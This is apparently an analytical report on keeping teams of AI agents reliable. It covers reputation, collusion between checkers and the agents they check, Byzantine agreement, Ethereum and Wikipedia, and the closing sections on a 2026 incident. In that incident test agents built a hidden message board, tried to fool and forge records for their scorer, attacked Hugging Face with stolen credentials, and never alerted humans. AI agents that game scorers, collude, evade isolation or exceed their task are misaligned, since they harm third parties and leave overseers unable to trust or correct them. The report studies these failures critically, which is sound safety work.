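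If players can change names freely, one can defect and then return as a newcomer under a new name. The remedy is to let established players defect against newcomers at first. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player 1. If it then returns as a newcomer, it loses 1 instead of gaining 1 in its next meeting with an established player, which leaves it 2 worse off in that meeting. Defecting and changing names is therefore not worthwhile for a player that is likely enough to stay in the game.

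These dues also fall on honest newcomers, and each such meeting produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is for everybody to stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single malicious player or accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole community.

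Distrust of newcomers would be a heavy burden on AI agents, because new ones arrive constantly. If the battery team distrusted every agent without a record, it would distrust nearly every agent it started.

### Giving agents a lasting identity

Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which make a new name expensive but exclude people who would gain little from taking part. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given setting, such as a group of support forums. Cryptography can enforce this limit while hiding the person's real name.

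Their scheme relies on being able to count people. A limit of one per agent would be meaningless if an operator can make a thousand agents in a few hours, so the limit has to apply to the principal. All the agents that a firm runs on one platform would then share its record, or a deposit that the platform can seize. The firm remembers the loss even if its agents don't, and it can change their instructions or replace them.

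Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a proposal by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues for markets of AI agents, which includes permanent cryptographic identities and public records that nobody can alter. A cryptographic key can prove that a message comes from whoever holds the key, but not that the holder is still using the same model. A firm could build a good record with a reliable model and then switch to a cheaper one. To reveal the switch, the record would have to include which model and instructions produced each action.

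Copies raise the opposite problem. If one of ten identical battery reviewers approves figures without reading them, the other nine probably have the same tendency. Suspending only the offender would achieve little, so it makes sense to keep a record for the model as well as for each agent. A penalty also can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. The Cournot experiment dealt with this by including each firm's standing in its prompt every round.

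Even if the technology works, a lasting identity makes it easier to trace what a user's agents have done, and some users, such as whistle-blowers, have good reasons to avoid that. Reputation also performed poorly in *CoopEval*, where agents had reliable histories but made little use of them. Attaching deposits and limits to principals looks like the better first step, because it doesn't depend on agents judging one another well.

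Permanent names would also help agents collude. Sellers who recognise one another can punish a price cut more precisely, and the condition that keeps two honest checkers careful will also keep a cartel together.

### When a checker cooperates with the agent it checks

Separating an agent from its checker achieves nothing if the two trade favours. Such cooperation is a failure, because the rest of the team depends on the checker to object.

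Two battery agents might review each other's work every week. If both approve everything unread, each saves effort and gets 3. An agent that reports the other's errors earns a bonus and gets 5 that week, but the other then does the same to it, and both get 1 from then on. The payoffs are the same as in the weekly exchange of careful checks, but here the agents cooperate by staying silent about errors. They keep silent if δ is at least 0.5, which harms the readers of the report. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm everyone outside the group that cooperates.

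A designer therefore has to weaken the incentives to cooperate between a reviewer and the agent it reviews, even though it would strengthen them elsewhere. Raising the reporting agent's payoff from 5 to 9 would raise the minimum δ at which fear of retaliation keeps the reviewer silent to 0.75. Alternatively, software could draw each reviewer at random from the other nine agents. The same two agents would then meet only one week in nine on average, which would raise the minimum δ to 0.9.

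Random assignment stops working if everyone can see who reported whom, because the whole group can then retaliate. The operator should know each checker's record but keep it from the agents under review, who would otherwise learn which checkers are lenient. In Gujarat, plants could choose auditors who were known to be lenient.

Competition authorities also use leniency, which spares the first cartel member to confess from punishment. The battery team could pay 4 to an agent that exposes a partner it trades favours with, and fine the partner 9. The reward should stay below the fine, or two agents could stage a conspiracy, report it and split the profit.

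None of these measures helps much if the drafter and the reviewer are copies of one model that are lenient with each other out of habit. They have no agreement for a bonus to break, and a new random partner would be just as lenient. In that case the team needs a reviewer that works differently, such as a program that opens page 12 and compares the number.

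## How Wikipedia and fault-tolerant computing combine several safeguards

A program that compares the battery figure with page 12 can fail too, so a team needs several safeguards that don't all fail together. Computer engineers have built systems that keep working when some of their parts behave arbitrarily, and Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a mostly reliable encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. Both kinds of system get dependable results from unreliable members, but they require different conditions.

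### Agreement when some members lie

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the other generals, his lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals stand for processors in a computer system, and the traitors for processors that fail in arbitrary ways, for instance by sending different values to different parts of the system.

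Three generals can't solve this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander sent conflicting orders, the lieutenants only have to do the same thing. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which has happened, so he always has to obey the commander. The same goes for Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. Before Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a faulty one.

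A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander and follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three generals, who cannot cope with one traitor. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of three of the nine. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to survive f arbitrary failures. Unforgeable signatures lower this to 2f + 1 because they prevent a traitor from misquoting others.

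With ten generals and up to three traitors, the 1982 method takes 3,609 messages to pass on a single order, because lieutenants also relay what others relayed to them. In 1999, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov made such agreement practical with a protocol that needs far fewer messages.

### Ten members, three faults

Suppose a team of ten agents votes on which capacity-loss figure goes into the battery report, and up to three may be faulty. The faulty ones might never answer, so the team must be able to decide with seven votes. Any two sets of seven agents share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of those are faulty, so at least one is sound, and a sound member never votes for two conflicting figures. The team therefore cannot approve 1.4 with one set of seven votes and 4.1 with another.

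Nine agents would not be enough. They would have to decide with six votes, and two groups of six may share only three members, all of them faulty. With 3f + 1 members and 2f + 1 votes per decision, the overlap is always at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

This guarantees agreement, but the agreed figure can still be false. If all ten agents take 1.4 from the notes and none opens the laboratory test, they will approve 1.4 unanimously, even with the protocol working as designed. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. They did not try to define a bad plan, reasoning that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. That reasoning is fair for a battle plan, but a question of fact has a right answer even when the vote is close.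 If four sound agents vote for 4.1 and three for 1.4, three faulty agents can vote for 1.4 and make the wrong figure win by six to four.

The guarantee also requires that no more than three agents fail on the same question. If each of ten agents fails on 5 per cent of questions, independently of the others, four or more fail together on about one question in a thousand. If the agents are copies of one model and always fail together, all ten fail on 5 per cent of questions, so the limit is exceeded about fifty times as often.

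### Ethereum's separate programs

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. Operators put down a deposit to run validators, which vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final, and practically impossible to undo, when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Several teams have written separate programs, called clients, for this work. Each validator relies on a consensus client to handle the voting and an execution client to check the transactions.

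*Mainnet postmortems*, by the team behind the consensus client Prysm, explains that if a bug stops a client with more than a third of the network, the remaining validators cannot reach the two-thirds needed to make new blocks final. If a client with more than two-thirds accepts an invalid block, it can make that block final. Four recent bugs had very different effects.

| Incident | Clients with the fault | Effect |
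|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Prysm (a third of the network) and Teku | Participation in voting fell as low as 31 per cent, and finality stopped twice |
| February 2025, on a test network | Geth, Nethermind and Besu (together most of the network) | Most validators voted for an invalid block |
| September 2025 | Reth (about 5 per cent) | A small share of nodes stalled |
| December 2025 | Prysm (about a fifth) | Participation fell to about 75 per cent, but finality continued |

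Diversity limited the damage in the last two incidents. Reth's fault stayed contained because its share was so small, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s network robustness shines despite Paradigm’s Reth client hiccup*. In December, Prysm exhausted its resources by rebuilding old states of the network to check certain votes. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, but users noticed little.

In May 2023, two separately written clients struggled with the same kind of outdated vote, much as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Lighthouse, another client, kept running because it discarded those votes. The Prysm team considers discarding them the better choice in this case, but says it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing versions. Running clients with different designs therefore protects the network in more situations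 than having every client copy the one that did best last time.

The test-network failure is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the number of clients. Seri-Levi reports in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that three separately written programs accepted the same invalid block because all three had the same wrong setting. Developers found the cause within an hour, but by then most validators had voted for the block, and the network went a long time without finality.

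Ethereum also shows how hard concentration is to control. After December's incident, Prysm's team estimated that Lighthouse's share might exceed 56 per cent, uncomfortably close to two-thirds. In 2026, DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* reported a security firm's claim that a bug its AI tool had found in Nethermind could have affected nearly 40 per cent of validators, though nobody exploited it. Client shares are also hard to measure. Adrian's *Ethereum Client-Diversität* reports that in September 2026 one tracker, which relied on a classifier that no longer worked, put Teku at 99.8 per cent, while a second put Lighthouse at 51 per cent and a third put Teku at 54 per cent.

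### Byzantine agreement among language models

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can reach this kind of agreement. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds of discussion to settle on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. With no malicious agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. With the larger of the two models, merely mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

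When the researchers added real malicious agents to eight honest ones, most failures were timeouts, and groups seldom agreed on an improper value. For a battery report, a missed deadline is better than a false figure, although an attacker who only wants to stop the work would still succeed.

The test covered two small Qwen3 models, and the agents had to work out a procedure by talking. Without malicious agents, a program could solve the task in one exchange of messages by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about agents that use a proper protocol.

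*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports this reading. Fifteen honest agents based on a small Llama model sometimes failed to agree, even when there were few enough malicious agents that theory guaranteed agreement was possible. A standard filter that screens out extreme proposals raised success to about 100 per cent. The malicious agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes without knowing about the filter. Such a filter could also make the battery error worse. If nine agents have copied 1.4 and one has opened the test and found 4.1, the filter could discard 4.1 as extreme.

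Other designs filter answers by quality. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has each agent judge how far to trust the answers it receives, because a malicious agent can lie about its own confidence. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), worker agents answer at the same time and separate evaluators score the answers. Many earlier systems instead rely on a leader, and a run of malicious leaders can force the group to restart repeatedly, which is slow because each attempt means waiting for language models. Jo reports better answers, though the evaluators may share the workers' mistakes.

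*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as honest faults, which lets it use 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faults. For three faults, that means seven agents, which is enough if one trusted program collects all the votes, since four sound agents outvote three mistaken ones. The paper likens these errors to crashes, but a crashed machine gives no answer, whereas mistaken agents can all give the same plausible answer. Using seven agents also doesn't guarantee that at most three will be mistaken.

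These results suggest letting ordinary software run the voting, with agents supplying only the judgments.

### Wikipedia's layers

Ethereum tries to settle whether a block is valid before it becomes final, while Wikipedia publishes most edits at once and corrects them afterwards. Suppose a visitor replaces a paragraph about batteries with insults. An automatic filter may refuse the edit. If it goes through, ClueBot NG, a bot that scores edits with a neural network, will probably undo it quickly. Volunteer patrollers use software to review recent edits and deal with much of what the bot misses. People with the page on their watchlist, who often know the subject, also see the change. Editors argue about disputed changes on a discussion page, and administrators can block an account or restrict who may edit. The public history keeps earlier versions and records who saved each one, so anyone can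 quickly restore the old paragraph.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examines how well the other layers worked during these outages. Bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long. A smaller share of edits was undone promptly, but editors eventually undid the bad ones. The other layers therefore replaced the bot, although correction was slower and people had more work.

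The outages were not a controlled experiment, but a change in vandalism seems unlikely to have caused them. More importantly, the study counts only edits that somebody undid, so it can't show how much damage got past every layer.

A visitor who changes 4.1 to 1.4 is much harder to catch than one who posts insults. The Bertelsmann Foundation's project reframe[Tech] points out that bots cannot understand an article's context or check what lies behind a link. A patroller may mistake the change for an ordinary correction. Suppose the bot misses 50 per cent of bad edits, patrollers miss 40 per cent and page watchers miss 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of bad edits survive. But for plausible false numbers, they might miss 100, 95 and 90 per cent, so about 86 per cent would survive. Good average results can hide this weakness because most vandalism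 is crude.

Hoaxes exploit the same weakness. Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec found in 2016 that Wikipedia's editors detect most hoax articles quickly, but that a few survive for a long time and other websites cite them. For more than five years, English Wikipedia had an article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war in seventeenth-century India that never happened. Reviewers labelled it a "good article" before anyone had checked its sources, the same mistake as with the battery figure. An editor exposed the hoax in 2012 after finding that the books it cited didn't seem to exist.

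The safeguards can also drive people away. In 2013, Aaron Halfaker, Stuart Geiger and colleagues linked the decline in Wikipedia's active editors since 2007 to the rejection of well-meaning newcomers, often through automated tools. The study was observational, and people may also have left because the obvious articles were already written. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014) found that reviewing drafts before publication made newcomers less productive. Wikipedia may therefore be losing some of the future patrollers and watchers it depends on.

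### Which of these conditions agents meet

Ethereum cannot easily undo a final block, so it needs independent clients and a reliable count of who may vote. Wikipedia accepts contributors under almost any name because edits are easy to undo. A team of agents could accept drafts as openly as Wikipedia accepts edits, and reserve stricter voting for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing the report or sending a laboratory's data to another company.

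**Independent failures.** Agents are weakest on independence, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. A team could limit each model to three of the ten places, which would keep a fault in one model within the limit on faulty members. But the Ethereum test network had three separate programs and still failed because they shared a setting. Agents can also share instructions, sources and training data. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore treats the idea that different providers and prompts make agents independent as a hypothesis that needs evidence. It replaces the count of faulty members with a limit on how much support one wrong answer could gather. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) chooses voters by how strongly their errors have been correlated on similar decisions. Both methods need past cases with known answers, which are often scarce.

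**Stable identity.** The Byzantine method assumes that whoever receives a message knows who sent it. Ethereum also requires a deposit for each validator. Copying an agent requires no deposit, so if each of three faulty agents among ten starts nine copies, 30 of the 37 agents are faulty. As Yang and colleagues point out, a claim that a system survives a given fraction of malicious members means little without a definition of who counts as a member. The fraction can also rise without new members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that sound agents can become compromised during a run as malicious instructions spread between them. An operator that starts every agent itself can fix the membership, but it still has to protect sound agents from being compromised.

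**Easy reversal.** Agents that keep notes in files have an advantage, because software can store every version and restore any of them instantly. But restoring the entry does not repair the code, the summary or another agent's memory. Lighthouse's developers had a similar problem on the test network, where their program had locked on to the invalid chain. They added a command that made the program ignore the bad block and everything built on it. With provenance records, the battery team could likewise ignore 1.4 and everything derived from it, but they could not recall a file that had already gone to another company.

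**Time to react.** Wikipedia can tolerate slow correction because a bad edit usually doesn't get worse before someone fixes it. In December 2025, Prysm's developers announced a workaround about 109 minutes after the trouble began. At 30 requests a second, one of the programs that flooded Anthropic's job queue would have made nearly 200,000 requests in that time. Automatic limits can take effect sooner. According to *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, Ethereum's clients had stopped accepting blocks from outside builders by 3.22 that morning, eight minutes before Prysm's team received its first reports. The builders had not caused the fault, so this precaution interrupted a normal service. A team of agents could similarly stop publishing and sending files when something unusual happens, but keep drafting.

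**Members who care about the result.** Many of Wikipedia's volunteers watch pages because they want them to be right. Ethereum's operators have money at stake, and during the December incident they missed rewards of about 382 ether, the network's currency. Participation recovered to above 95 per cent within three hours of the workaround appearing. A promised reward seems to do little for a language model, and nobody has shown that an instruction to care about accuracy makes a model watch a page for years. A rejected entry won't discourage an agent from contributing again, though.

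The Ethereum Foundation's security team uses several checks to depend less on agents' motives. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes groups of agents that search Ethereum's code for bugs and coordinate through shared files. They found, among other bugs, one that let an attacker remotely crash a networking component used by consensus clients. A suspected bug counts only if the agent supplies a test that makes the real software fail and that also runs for someone who did not write it. Other agents recheck each candidate, the team records what produced it, and a person makes the final decision.

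The test doesn't depend on how confident an agent sounds, but it can still pass for the wrong reason. Some programs crashed only in a version meant for developers, and some tests gave a function a value that no attacker could supply. Most candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and Baxevanis does not publish the team's acceptance rates. The agents have made possible bugs easy to find, so most of the work is now judging them. If the agents improve faster than the judging does, the number of unchecked claims will grow.

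## What large populations of agents have done outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test developed their own procedures, whereas the agents that search Ethereum's code for bugs follow one that people designed. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a place to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

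Two reports from 26 August 2026 give the fullest account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after studying the agents' messages and private reasoning. OpenAI described the events and its response in a technical report.

### How a shared aim formed

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are unintentionally impossible to break into this way. An agent given one of these programs could not succeed honestly, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

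On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on the message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At first they mostly asked for help with their own tasks. By 10 July most messages were about how to fool the automatic scorer, since that would help every agent, while a solution to one task was of little use to agents with other tasks. Each agent already wanted a passing score and the board let them pursue it together, so no one had to plan the change or persuade the agents to want something new.

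An agent with the same task as the first poster, but a much larger budget, then took over that poster's notes and began to organise the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules that let a job have an owner and let others call for a "HOLD" or a "VETO". These rules worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

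Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could end their runs. One agent agreed, reasoning, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, unlike in the public goods games, where some reasoning models kept their tokens. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain the difference, but they did not investigate it.

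Huang and colleagues proposed reducing free-riding by using agents that value the group's total payoff. That would not have helped here, because these agents already valued the group's success but counted only the other agents on the board as the group, not Hugging Face or OpenAI.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these flags for a perfect score. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of the group's later work, including most of its interest in Hugging Face, was an attempt to get round this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

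This was epistemic contamination on a large scale. The first poster described the scorer as "strict" in its handover to the new organiser, and hundreds of agents then worked on the problem. The belief was reasonable at first because it came from a genuine source. But the agents could not learn from the paper how OpenAI had configured its own version of the test, and those on the board treated the matter as settled.

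It was also very hard to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents left small programs behind to report on the scorer after they stopped. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found none that reported a pass or a fail.

The agents were better at correcting beliefs about something they could observe. Their machines sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support when agents reported resets without heavy memory use. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave of resets, others quickly pointed out the error. A later forecast was also wrong, but it had already persuaded some agents to hurry their experiments. This fits the earlier experiments, in which agents resisted a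 falsehood better when they had something to check it against.

### How later arrivals joined the attack

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent announced a successful technique and another reproduced it, the share rose above 90 per cent within hours. Agents that first found the board during this period joined almost immediately.

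This resembles a cascade, except that the newcomers could see some of the grounds for the others' choices. The messages contained working tools and real results, which gave the newcomers good evidence that the attack was possible but none that it was allowed, and many recognised that it was not. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent seems to have treated the others' participation as permission.

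Direct orders played a smaller part. An AI model labeled 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as having an assignment or a share of divided work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. The labels could overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check them in detail.

Many of the roughly 500 agents on the board that did not attack were inactive at the time, so their absence does not show that they refused. A better comparison uses the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent joined, so at most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues describe one clear refusal, by an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but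 chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The group did stop one of its members on ethical grounds. An agent wanted to use an account it had broken into to email the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears, from its name, to be the one that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The agents could therefore enforce limits on one another, but they did not use this ability to stop the attack.

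None of the agents told a person what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. Some raised the problem on the board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

If 1,200 agents had each independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, there would have been a 5 per cent chance that none did. The absence of reports therefore suggests that each agent's chance of reporting was below about 1 in 400 under these conditions. But the agents read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent observations.

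### Who noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, when some had tasks that needed files they could not reach. An internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an improvised board in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

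On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service that carried their messages. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident-response leaders had not understood what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

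A new board appeared the next day. Some of the agents that built it had trained during the weeks when the old one was available, so erasing the messages may not have removed a learned habit. However, the agent that started the main board seems to have worked out the idea independently. In its reasoning, it treated communication through the service as a discovery, and it did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier.

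No safeguard inside the test ended the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

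### The safeguards one by one

The design called for information to be kept separate, but the separation failed. Once agents could communicate, nothing limited who could write to the board or under what name. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. Like provenance records, the signatures did not show whether a message was true. Agents also separated information for their own purposes, warning some newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their task so that a scorer reading the newcomers' records would find nothing suspicious.

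There was little diversity among the attackers. About 95 per cent ran on one internal OpenAI research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. This similarity may have helped them cooperate, since agents often understood messages that seemed too terse for anyone without their shared background. It is unclear whether a more varied group would have behaved better. GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 10 per cent of the transcripts in the dataset that mention the board but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. Its agents may have been less willing to attack, or they may have had smaller budgets or run at different times.

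During the test, the agents checked one another's technical claims, but nobody independently checked their conduct. Several agents reproduced a new technique before it spread, but none was assigned to ask whether using it was allowed. OpenAI had also switched off the automatic review it applies to its products, to measure what the models could do. It maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which is plausible but was not tested by the incident. OpenAI's security monitoring did work at least twice before the attack, but the people who received the alerts misjudged what they had found.

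Expecting a check does not always deter cheating, and a check can be worth little if the agents under review can alter what the checker reads. The agents believed a strict scorer would judge them, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify the record they thought it would read. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain forged results, all of them small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

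The agents seem to have had no duty to report one another. Their instructions said which flaw they could use, but neither account mentions an instruction to report or a channel for doing so. The record therefore cannot show whether such a duty would have worked. An agent that dismissed reporting as outside its task might have reported if that had been part of the task. But the agents ignored the limits in their instructions when their peers did, so they might have ignored this duty too.

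### An arena that paid less than it announced

The July agents belonged to one company and had no formal system of rewards. In October 2026, a public arena called AITRAP opened with 22 agents, each running on a different commercial model. The agents build chains of reasoning steps and earn credits for adding to them. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studied the arena's first nine days, in which the agents produced about 96,000 steps.

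The arena announced that extending a chain at a depth of four or more would multiply the reward by ten. The code usually awarded the basic 100 credits, a bonus of 180 and a deferred 5, for a total of 2.85 times the basic reward. The arena recorded the deferred credits but did not pay them during the study, so agents received 2.8 times the basic reward. The bonus is nine times 20, so the announcement would have been correct if the basic reward had been 20. Lei and Lei list nine possible explanations for the discrepancy, including a difference in accounting, a programming error and a deliberate choice.

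The bonus also depended on four conditions, partly to stop agents from profiting by extending their own steps. An agent that adds a step at depth five and then extends it gets no bonus. The next agent to extend that step gets none either, because only the first extension can earn the bonus. Giving the bonus for the first extension by a different agent would avoid this. Some steps met all four conditions and still earned no bonus. Lei and Lei suspect a fifth condition but could not identify it, even though the first author created the arena and introduced its rule changes.

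Calculations based on the written rules can therefore be wrong about the incentives agents actually face. In the earlier example, careful checking was worthwhile for the battery reviewer only if the bonus for each planted error was just over 22 or more. If faulty software paid only 28 per cent of that, the bonus would be about 6, and the reviewer would lose by checking carefully. A team could find such a fault by submitting a few reviews with known results and comparing the payments with those the rules specify.

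The study provides less evidence about how agents respond to rewards. The four highest-scoring agents held 97 per cent of the total score on 19 October and 49 per cent on 25 October, after the arena had changed both its tax on earnings and its rewards. But the second update also replaced some agents' fixed preference for extending chains with a different way of choosing moves, so the scores could have shifted even if no agent had reacted to the new rewards. Lei and Lei acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

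The study's independence is also limited. The first author states that he operates none of the 22 agents, but he created three test steps through one of them. The same agent produced all four steps that illustrate how the bonus works. Others can repeat part of the analysis because the arena's data are public, but the researchers did not archive four of their ten snapshots.

### What incident records can support

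A single well-documented incident can refute a claim that something will not happen. After July 2026, nobody can assume that agents will stay separate because their designer intended them to, or that at least one agent in a thousand will raise the alarm. The messages also show the order of events in unusual detail, including when each project started and who passed work to whom.

The incident cannot show how often agents behave this way. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied came from agents that used the message board. Most of these agents had impossible tasks and had already started looking for ways to cheat. Because this group was unusual, the 90 per cent share that joined the attack cannot be used to estimate how often the model would do so in general. Agents from other companies have also improvised message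 boards, but no one has published a count of comparable tests in which agents did not.

Causes are even harder to establish because the impossible tasks, the shared model, the training and the messages were all present together. Separating their effects would require rerunning the test and changing one at a time. OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident, and METR's investigators could not query it. The agreed scope of their investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR has called for investigations that trace misconduct to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

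Early accounts can also be misleading. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have thought of this as cheating. The transcripts later showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. Of the 100 agents examined, about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and they discovered the forged results only after OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

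The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second copy of the model then suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

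Some harm never produces an incident to investigate. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which agents bought and sold real items for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less, and because the assignment was random, the model is the likely cause. The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as the others did.
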